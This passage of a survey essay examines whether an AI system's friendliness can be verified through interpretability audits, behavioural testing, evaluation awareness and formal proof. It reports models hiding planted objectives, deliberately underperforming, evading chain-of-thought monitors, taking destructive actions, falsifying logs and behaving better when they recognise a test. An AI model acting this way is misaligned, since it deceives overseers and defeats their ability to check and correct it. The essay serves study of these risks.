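A capable system might hide its aims from that kind of search as well. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" that would let people reconstruct an AI's mental state at any past moment. An AI might conceal its plans and look normal from then on, but the recorder would preserve the moment when it decided to conceal them. Inspectors could search for that moment with tools invented later. He expected only very well-funded projects to afford a recorder, and he warned against trusting any inspection tool that the AI had touched.

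### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. In another 2025 exercise, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Black-box access, which shows an auditor only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify them.

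People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor. They gave each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, using conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They also used two kinds of training against confessing. One taught the model to imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger kind also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

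The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied pieces of text, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

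Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five white-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity. The table gives the average change in the auditor's success rate compared with conversation alone.

| How the researchers implanted the behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | 6.7 percentage points better | 3.5 points worse |
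| Conversations showing it | less than 1 point of change | 3.8 points worse |

White-box tools can make an auditor less successful by sending it after false leads. One tool pushed the target models' internal activity towards honesty, but the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%.

In one group of models, conversation alone exposed a hidden hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label, raised this to 8. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activity in words, raised it to 14. A black-box tool did slightly better, with 15.

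Even at the best of these rates, a model that passes an audit may still be hiding something. Suppose one model in ten hides something of this kind, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. After a clean result with the best tool, the chance that a model is hiding something falls from 10% to about 4.5%. For the hardest group of models, where success averaged 22.2% across all tools, it falls only to about 8%.

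Those figures may overstate the auditor's ability, because it knew there was something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops on its own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour will help with behaviour that arises naturally.

In a newer study, *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for planted biases about race, gender and age. It found racial biases most often and age biases least often. With black-box tools, its success closely tracked how often each model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that auditors were picking up on what the models wrote about their biases.

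### When the written reasoning becomes less informative

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of working notes, before they answer or act. These notes are the easiest part of a model's reasoning to inspect because they are in ordinary language. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called reading the notes a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over AI agents.

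OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, which defines monitorability as how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include such information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks.

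OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent text, so Astra may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's concern about evasion is based largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. Its other tests suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, some of that drop could be due to Astra's reasoning being less informative rather than its conduct being better.

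Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

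### What companies find inside their models

Anthropic uses such methods in its system cards. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware, while acting, that these actions were transgressive. Supporters of the inspection view hope for findings like this because they help distinguish a model that doesn't recognise a boundary, and needs better information, from one that recognises it and carries on, and needs different priorities.

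Such findings depend on how researchers label what they see. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods, lists features found in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers also estimate which features contribute to an action. But a feature that is active when a model reads about guilt doesn't necessarily show that the model feels guilty or will hold back.

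These methods play a limited part in Anthropic's overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour unnoticed is very unlikely. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the models being assessed, and an assessment of their alignment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support a stronger conclusion to the extent that they are independent, since a shared error would weaken all four.

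*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about the card for another Claude model. The AI systems that helped evaluate the model came largely from the same model family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The post concludes only that the evidence doesn't justify some of the confidence in the card, not that the model is unsafe.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of how models behaved in incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for later models. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating for one of the newest, Claude Mythos 5.2.

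### Whether there are values to read

All this assumes that a system has values that an inspector can find. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour reveals little about its values. Their paper is about machines learning what people want, but the mathematics applies equally to people studying a machine.

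They describe an agent with three terms. Its policy π specifies what it does in every possible situation. Its reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what it wants. Its planner p turns what it wants into what it does, and contains all its skill, bias and stupidity. Hence

π = p(R).

An observer sees π and wants to recover R. But for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two, if only one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Suppose a kitchen robot brings tea whenever anyone asks. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this perfectly:

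| Planner | Score for bringing tea | Score for not bringing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest score | 1 | 0 | tea |
| Picks the lowest score | −1 | 0 | tea |
| Ignores scores and always brings tea | 0 | 0 | tea |

According to these explanations, the robot wants to bring tea, wants to avoid bringing tea but always chooses what it likes least, or wants nothing.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. The three pairs in the table add only a few lines to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

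Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to describe that person's biases in detail. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible account is the shortest. But any account has an opposite of about the same length. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward turns "wants people to flourish and plans well" into "wants people to suffer and plans perfectly badly".

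In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the two systems eventually behave differently, so observers would learn which was which, though perhaps too late. But the opposite accounts of the tea robot make the same predictions in every situation, so no observation could ever tell them apart. A supporter of the effects criterion might reply that nobody needs to tell them apart, because a difference that never affects behavior doesn't hurt anyone.

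That reply works only while the robot stays as it is. Suppose engineers want to give a trusted robot's values to a more capable successor that plans well. The successor will bring tea if they extract the first set of scores in the table, but it will prevent anyone from getting tea if they extract the second.

### Reading the program

People inspecting a machine can look at more than its behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider how much that helps. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she chooses to call and compare hands.

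Alice may have called because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his behaviour that she will probably lose. The call alone is consistent with both explanations, but her algorithm might show which is right. If she wants money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. If she wants to seduce Bob, it estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

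But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance. A program runs the same way whatever its programmer named the variables, and a trained neural network has no such names. The result therefore counts against reading values off a program as well as inferring them from behaviour. An inspector might know every step a machine takes and still have to assume which steps express aims, which express beliefs and which are mistakes.

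Anthropic met a practical version of this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that they associated with the model's awareness of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Although the researchers had found and altered this activity, they still didn't know what it was for. The model may have been behaving better because it recognised a test, or the activity may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also be present in real use.

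Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and how rational they are, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which aims are likely and what behaviour is roughly sensible. Researchers could write down a few such assumptions, perhaps that an agent's aims change more slowly than its beliefs, and infer the rest from data. But assumptions that suit people may not suit a machine.

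Engineers could instead build a system with a separate part meant to hold its goals, as in the designs that Yudkowsky discussed. They would then know where to look for the goals, though they would still have to check that the goals were there. This is little help with today's language models, which acquire their dispositions in training.

Inspectors can also aim for less than a full account of a system's values. They might look for signs that a model registers a target as real, predict how it will act if they suppress those signs, and test the prediction. That may be enough to forecast the system's effects, but someone who thinks friendliness consists of having good values also needs a rule for deciding which parts of a machine count as its values.

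## Whether observed behaviour can establish friendliness

Inspectors can't yet reliably read an AI system's values, so most evidence about these systems comes from watching what they do. Developers put a system through thousands of trials and count how often it does something harmful. Even a system with no failures in these trials could still have a surprising number of them later.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

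Suppose a system has a fixed chance p of failing in any one trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

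After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 3,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

People might tolerate 3,000 rude replies, but they would not tolerate 3,000 wrong doses of a drug. If they will accept at most a one in 1,000 chance that any of the ten million uses causes a failure nobody could recover from, the rate of such failures has to be below about one in ten billion. Testers would need some thirty billion trials without such a failure to support that claim.

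The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the scenario almost entirely determines whether the system fails, those 10,000 runs provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. Failures in use can also cluster. Copies of a model share weaknesses, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make thousands fail on the same day.

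The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use. A medical system that does well on common illnesses may do badly on rare ones, and testers can reduce this problem by drawing their cases from real hospitals. The problem is harder when a system behaves differently because it recognises a test, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Suppose a system misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it classifies only 2% of the test runs that way. Then only 200 of the 10,000 runs could have revealed misbehaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is 3/200, or 1.5%. If it recognises every test, the clean record gives no information about how it behaves outside tests.

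### A driver's test for values

Counting failures ignores what testers may know about how a system chooses its actions. With enough of that knowledge, a few questions can establish more than millions of trials. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a kind of driver's test, a short set of questions that a person could put to any robot. Under the paper's assumptions, any robot that passes is certain to be aligned, meaning that whatever it does is the best choice by the person's own standards.

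They assume that the robot is rational, so it always picks the action with the highest total score under some reward function. They also assume that the person and the robot both score situations using a weighted sum of the same known features, though their weights may differ. The tester doesn't know the robot's weights.

Suppose a robot can deliver parcels to a house by three routes through the garden. The owner scores each square of path −1 and each square of flowerbed −10.

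| Route | Path squares | Flowerbed squares | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main path | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Long way round | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Short cut | 2 | 2 | −22 |

Let a and b be the robot's own weights for path and flowerbed. It prefers the main path to the long way round if 6a > 8a, which means a is negative. It prefers the main path to the short cut if 6a > 2a + 2b, which means b is less than 2a. The owner can check both conditions by asking the robot which route it prefers in each pair. If it chooses the main path both times, it will always take the main path, whatever its exact weights.

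Adding a fourth route with four squares of path and four of flowerbed would not require a third question, because any robot that passes the first two would also avoid that route. A finite test can be enough in general for the same reason. Each comparison between a best action and a worse one puts a condition on the robot's weights. A world with finitely many situations and actions gives finitely many conditions, and the tester can drop those that follow from the others. In a small simulated world where a robot has to cross an island without entering the water, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions to verify any robot.

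Passing the test in one garden doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. A robot with weights of −3 for path and −7 for flowerbed passes here because it scores the main path at −18 and the short cut at −20. If the main path were ten squares long, the robot would score it at −30 and walk over the flowers, although the owner would still prefer the path. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can be enough to test a robot for an unlimited number of worlds that have the same situations and reward function. But their result requires a tester who can build any test world and see everything the robot would do in it.

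Testers who can only watch what the robot does in chosen situations can never verify alignment exactly. The robot might act differently the next time it faces the same situation, and a robot indifferent between all outcomes might happen to choose correctly throughout the test. Tests based on preferences were also less accurate with real people. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests sorted robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them had only six questions. A pilot study using real people's preferences produced a test with 72% accuracy.

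Today's language models don't fit these assumptions. Nobody has shown that they maximise a fixed reward function, and engineers have no complete list of the features that affect their choices. The same model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and its answers don't always match its actions, as Claude Mythos 5's simulated attacks showed. The questions work only if the answers are truthful, and a capable system with bad aims would have a reason to give whatever answers would pass the test.

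### Telling a test from real use

Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured it during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. They gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it will do things such as falsify a log or lie about its work. The share of runs in which the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that part of the training.

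OpenAI examined the rise further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). This part of the training was meant to improve the model's abilities. It came before any safety training and included no alignment tests, so the model had not simply learned to recognise tests it had practised on. In tests of its abilities, the model never said that it was in an alignment test, so it wasn't giving this label to everything. But in both kinds of test, it reasoned more about how somebody might be marking or monitoring its work. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also appeared in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

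More recent models differ widely in how often they mention being tested. The UK's AISI placed models in a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Forkast reports that in different tests by Apollo Research, the rate was 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

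A model that remarks on testing less often may be recognising fewer tests or mentioning fewer of those it recognises. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model remarks on testing in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

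Researchers can avoid relying on spontaneous remarks by asking models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

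Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice when nobody asks, while counting remarks gives a lower limit. The upper limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on how researchers build the collection. Which model had produced the record explained about 11% of the variation in the answers about real use, and ideally it would explain none.

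A third approach is to look for the distinction in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a signal in each of six models that separated test questions from real conversations fairly well, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the signal on a given question barely predicted whether the model would mention testing. This is good evidence that counting a model's remarks about testing can miss something, but the signal may partly reflect other differences between the two sets of questions, such as topic and style.

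Testers can make tests more realistic, up to a point. AISI copied the tools and working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and ran ordinary programming tasks in the copy. Most models did no better than chance at telling these runs from AISI staff's real use of Claude Code, and the best model was right 62% of the time. But models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests. Souly and colleagues argue that some of this may be unavoidable, because a model could reasonably suspect that such an unusual task is a test even in real use. If it would be equally suspicious there, the test may still be a reasonable guide to what it would do.

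### How awareness affects behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognition matters, Schoen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about this and related work, Hobbhahn (2025) says that covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Neither change fully determined what the models did. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may have had several competing goals, or may still have recognised the test without the words.

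Anthropic obtained a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, though *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that misbehaviour increased only in some cases. As with the later experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, the suppressed activity may also have had other functions, so reduced awareness of testing may not explain the whole change.

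Other findings suggest a smaller effect. OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about marking and monitoring as its training went on, but the company found no significant overall change in how often the model misbehaved in a scenario it followed closely. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and co-authors in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests between the two kinds of setting. It also cites Knecht and co-authors, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

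A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave in the way that earns good marks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised that its preferences were being tested and then chose against what it had been told the grader wanted. This was rare in o3 and closely related models. It was more common in GPT-5.5, but only when the instructions appeared in the user's message.

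Studies that rely on a model's remarks to tell whether it knows it is being tested may underestimate how much that awareness affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points to evidence that models trained on information about tests may behave more safely even when they never mention being tested. Comparing runs in which such a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would then miss much of the effect.

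One result from o3 shows how hard it can be to interpret an improvement. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs late in its capability training and in 0.7% after the rest of its training. Over the same period, the share of runs where it reasoned about marking or monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

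The experiments show that some models behave better when they recognise a test, but testers can't yet use them to calculate how much to discount a new model's clean record. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one of Anthropic's models because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable.

### Refuting and confirming

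Testing can show that a system is unfriendly much more easily than it can show that a system is friendly. This is true of any safety property, even if the criterion allows a small failure rate. Suppose a friendly system may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. A system that failed at exactly that rate would have less than a 0.5% chance of failing two or more times in 1,000 independent trials, so two failures in that many trials would be strong evidence that a system exceeds the limit. To support the claim that a system meets the limit, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble real use.

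A failure in a test can also mislead. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it recognises a simulation and concludes that its actions will have no consequences. Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation for its models' attacks on real organisations. Testers can often investigate a failure by changing the scenario and running it again, but with a clean record they have no particular event to investigate.

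Testers can reply that they don't need certainty. Regulators approve medicines without proof that the medicines will never harm anyone, and a company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how likely various failures are and how bad they would be. On this view, a test should be judged by whether it predicts what happens after release.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested OpenAI's models against that standard. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the predicted rates with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their main predictions before looking at the outcomes. Because the conversations came from real users,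 models showed about as little awareness of being tested as they did in ordinary use.

Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. However, common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a fault called calculator hacking, when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to reduce.

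This is the best evidence that testing can support decisions about everyday failures. People can measure those failures after release, learn from a bad forecast and correct the model. The method is less useful for a failure that happens once and can't be undone, because nobody would have past disasters to check the forecasts against. AISI's results have a related limitation. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might commit sabotage only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

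More experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Developers could publish forecasts of how agents will behave on long, consequential tasks, and outsiders could check them after release. If the forecasts remained accurate for models that are very good at recognising tests, there would be less reason to think that models behave well only because they are being tested. Forecasts that repeatedly predicted much better behaviour than occurred would support the sceptics.

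Researchers could also keep the task the same and vary whether a model believes the situation is real. They would need to know when it recognises a test, without relying on what it writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* takes a step towards this with a model trained to leave a marker in its output whenever it recognises a test. For ordinary models, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to internal workings, because awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests that use only inputs and outputs. If a model behaved the same whether or not it recognised the test, its clean record would deserve more weight. If it behaved worse when it believed the situation was real, testers could use the size of the difference to judge how far to discount the record.

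Neither kind of experiment would establish whether a system is friendly if it is waiting until people can no longer stop it. Testers can only simulate that situation, because creating it would be unsafe, and a system that knows this has a reason to behave well in every simulation.

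## Whether proof can establish friendliness

Testers can't safely put an AI system in a position where nobody could stop it, but a proof could cover that situation without anyone creating it. A proof can apply to every possible run of a program, so it can confirm a safety property, which no number of successful trials can do.

The makers of a simplified insulin pump want to show that a patient's blood sugar never falls below 4, where low blood sugar becomes dangerous. Each unit of insulin lowers the level by 1 point over the next hour, and nothing else lowers it. Once an hour, the pump takes a reading and gives two units if the reading is above 6 and none otherwise. After a reading above 6, the level falls by at most 2 points, so it stays above 4. After a reading of 6 or lower, it doesn't fall. The level of a patient who starts at 4 or above therefore never falls below 4, however long the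 pump runs.

### Why no checker works for every program

Engineers would like a general checker, a program that takes the code of any AI system and correctly reports whether the system will ever do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no such checker can exist. They start from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no program can solve for every program and every input. The proof takes four steps:

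1. Suppose that a checker exists and is always right.
2. Take any computation that is harmless in itself, and write a program that runs it to the end and then harms people.
3. This program does harm if the computation ends, and it is harmless if the computation goes on forever.
4. The checker's verdict therefore reveals whether the computation ends. Since this works for any computation, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

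Suppose the computation searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. A checker that worked on every program would have settled the conjecture. *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a version in which a language model writes a peaceful sentence about each step of the computation and calls for violence only if the computation ends.

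*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that defeats a checker more directly. The AI runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned".

Jilk (2016) showed in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that the same limit applies to almost any code of conduct. No program can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent always keeps to the code. Jilk represents an agent's career as a history of alternating actions and perceptions, and a code of conduct as the set of histories that count as good. The result holds for any code that rules something out and leaves the agent at least one good action at every point. The proof uses Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly sort all programs by a property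 of what they compute, unless every program has the property or none does.

These results imply that harm is easier to confirm than harmlessness. Someone who runs a harmful program in a simulation for long enough will eventually see the harm. But if nothing has happened yet, they can't always tell whether the program is harmless or just slow to cause harm. Testing has the same asymmetry, and it remains even for someone who has the complete code and unlimited time.

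### From every program to one design

But nobody needs to approve every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that any method for the halting problem must fail in infinitely many cases but may give correct answers in others. The pump is one program whose behaviour people can work out, and its makers could choose a simple rule to make the proof easy.

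Alfonseca and colleagues' example of a hard problem, identifying busy beavers, also shows that people can settle individual cases. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols among all those of a given size that eventually stop. No general method can decide whether a program is a busy beaver. In an earlier version of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they reported that about 40 machines with five internal states remained unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the best five-state machine then known, which dates from 1989, is the best possible.

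Engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this helps with superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or climate change would take in the state of the whole world, and they assume that it could simulate any other computer. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts their proof "but only for arbitrary programs", and the assumption about simulation doesn't quite extend the proof to a particular machine. A machine that can run any program its users submit need not act on every result. It could, for example, have no instruction for opening a laboratory door.

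The same objection applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. There may be no general way to tell whether such a system will finish every computation its users give it, but it may still be possible to prove that it will never open the door. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) reaches the related result that no computable procedure can reliably certify that a system has general intelligence, even if the system runs the procedure on itself. That result concerns capability, and a system may be friendly without being general.

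Jilk agrees that the theorem leaves room for proofs about particular agents, and gives the example of an agent that never acts. For useful agents, the work could be enormous, because engineers would need a new proof whenever they changed the code. If the agent learned, the proof would also have to cover everything it might learn from any series of inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate checks are possible, but write that at best these would have a very small error rate, not zero.

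### Building from parts already proved safe

Melo and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to be provably aligned from the start. Engineers would begin with a finite set of models and operations that they have proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They could build infinitely many aligned systems this way, though the method would not cover most programs.

The simplest such design filters the system's outputs. If a "judge function" rejects an output, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge accepts, so it never releases an output the judge would reject, whatever the model inside it produces. Jilk describes a similar device, a "deontological governor", and points out that engineers could verify it once and keep it while the agent learned. Bajgar and Horenovsky's human-rights filter has the same structure, except that its judge predicts what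 a court would decide.

A judge can't assess an output that never arrives, so Melo and colleagues also require the system to halt. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always ends, because it takes a fixed number of steps. But an agent feeds its outputs back in as new inputs, and this loop may go on forever. One remedy is a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Another is to give the agent the score

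U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t. If no reward exceeds 100 and the cost starts at 1 and doubles every hour, the cost reaches 128 after seven hours and the agent has nothing to gain by continuing. This works only on an agent that really maximises the score, whereas a counter would stop any agent.

If a system is certain to halt and its inputs have a fixed length, engineers could in principle test every input, but this is rarely practical. A 125-character message is about 1,000 bits long, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, or roughly 10³⁰¹. The filter avoids this search by checking only the outputs that actually occur.

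Melo and colleagues note that requiring a system to halt makes its alignment decidable but does not make it aligned. A program can release a virus and then halt. It can also start a second program that never halts, so a halting rule would also have to cover all the programs descended from it. Their guarantee depends on a correct judge function, which they assume already exists.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that the halting requirement only moves the difficulty. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no general procedure can determine whether a property holds for all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a self-modifying AI requires this broader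 guarantee because it might turn into any of them. The objection is fair for an AI with no limits on what it can become, but Melo and colleagues propose building only systems with such limits.

He also proves that, for some ways of self-modifying, no procedure can tell in every case whether a safe program will still be safe after its next change. He concludes from this that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose a program answers every question with the same number, and "safe" means that it always answers. Its rule for rewriting itself is to add 2 to the answer if it is even, and to stop answering forever if it is odd. This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions because it can turn a safe program, such as one that answers 1, into an unsafe one. But a program that starts at 0 will answer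 2, then 4, then 6. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet we can easily prove that it will always answer.

### Who checks the checker

Even a proof about a single design may contain a mistake. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that we can't trust a proof more than we trust whoever or whatever checked it. That checker needs its own checker, and so on without end. A checker that verified itself could contain an error that makes it wrongly report that it is correct. In practice the chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify.

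Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can raise confidence but never to 100%. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. The undecidability results rule out a method that works for every program, but his argument applies even to a proof about a single simple program such as the pump's. It assumes only that every checker is fallible, so, as he points out, it also applies to his own paper.

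Using several checkers helps more if their mistakes are independent. If three checkers each have an independent 1% chance of missing an error, the chance that all three miss it is 0.01³, or one in a million. If all three rely on the same faulty definition, they are no better than one at catching the errors it causes.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the regress to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. He argues that only a general AI could fully audit another general AI, so each supervisor would be as hard to verify as the system below it. But a supervisor can require the system to supply a proof of its safety and then check each step, which is far easier than finding the proof. A program that checks proofs can be short enough for people to examine line by line.

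### Löb's theorem

An AI system that builds a successor may have to do the checking itself, which raises a further problem. Jilk found one form of this problem in codes of conduct. A code that forbids building agents that would break it becomes undecidable, because whether an action is allowed can depend on what a new program will do, and no procedure can decide that in general. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to carry the same governor, but the successors would then need the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the first agent, with the same meanings.

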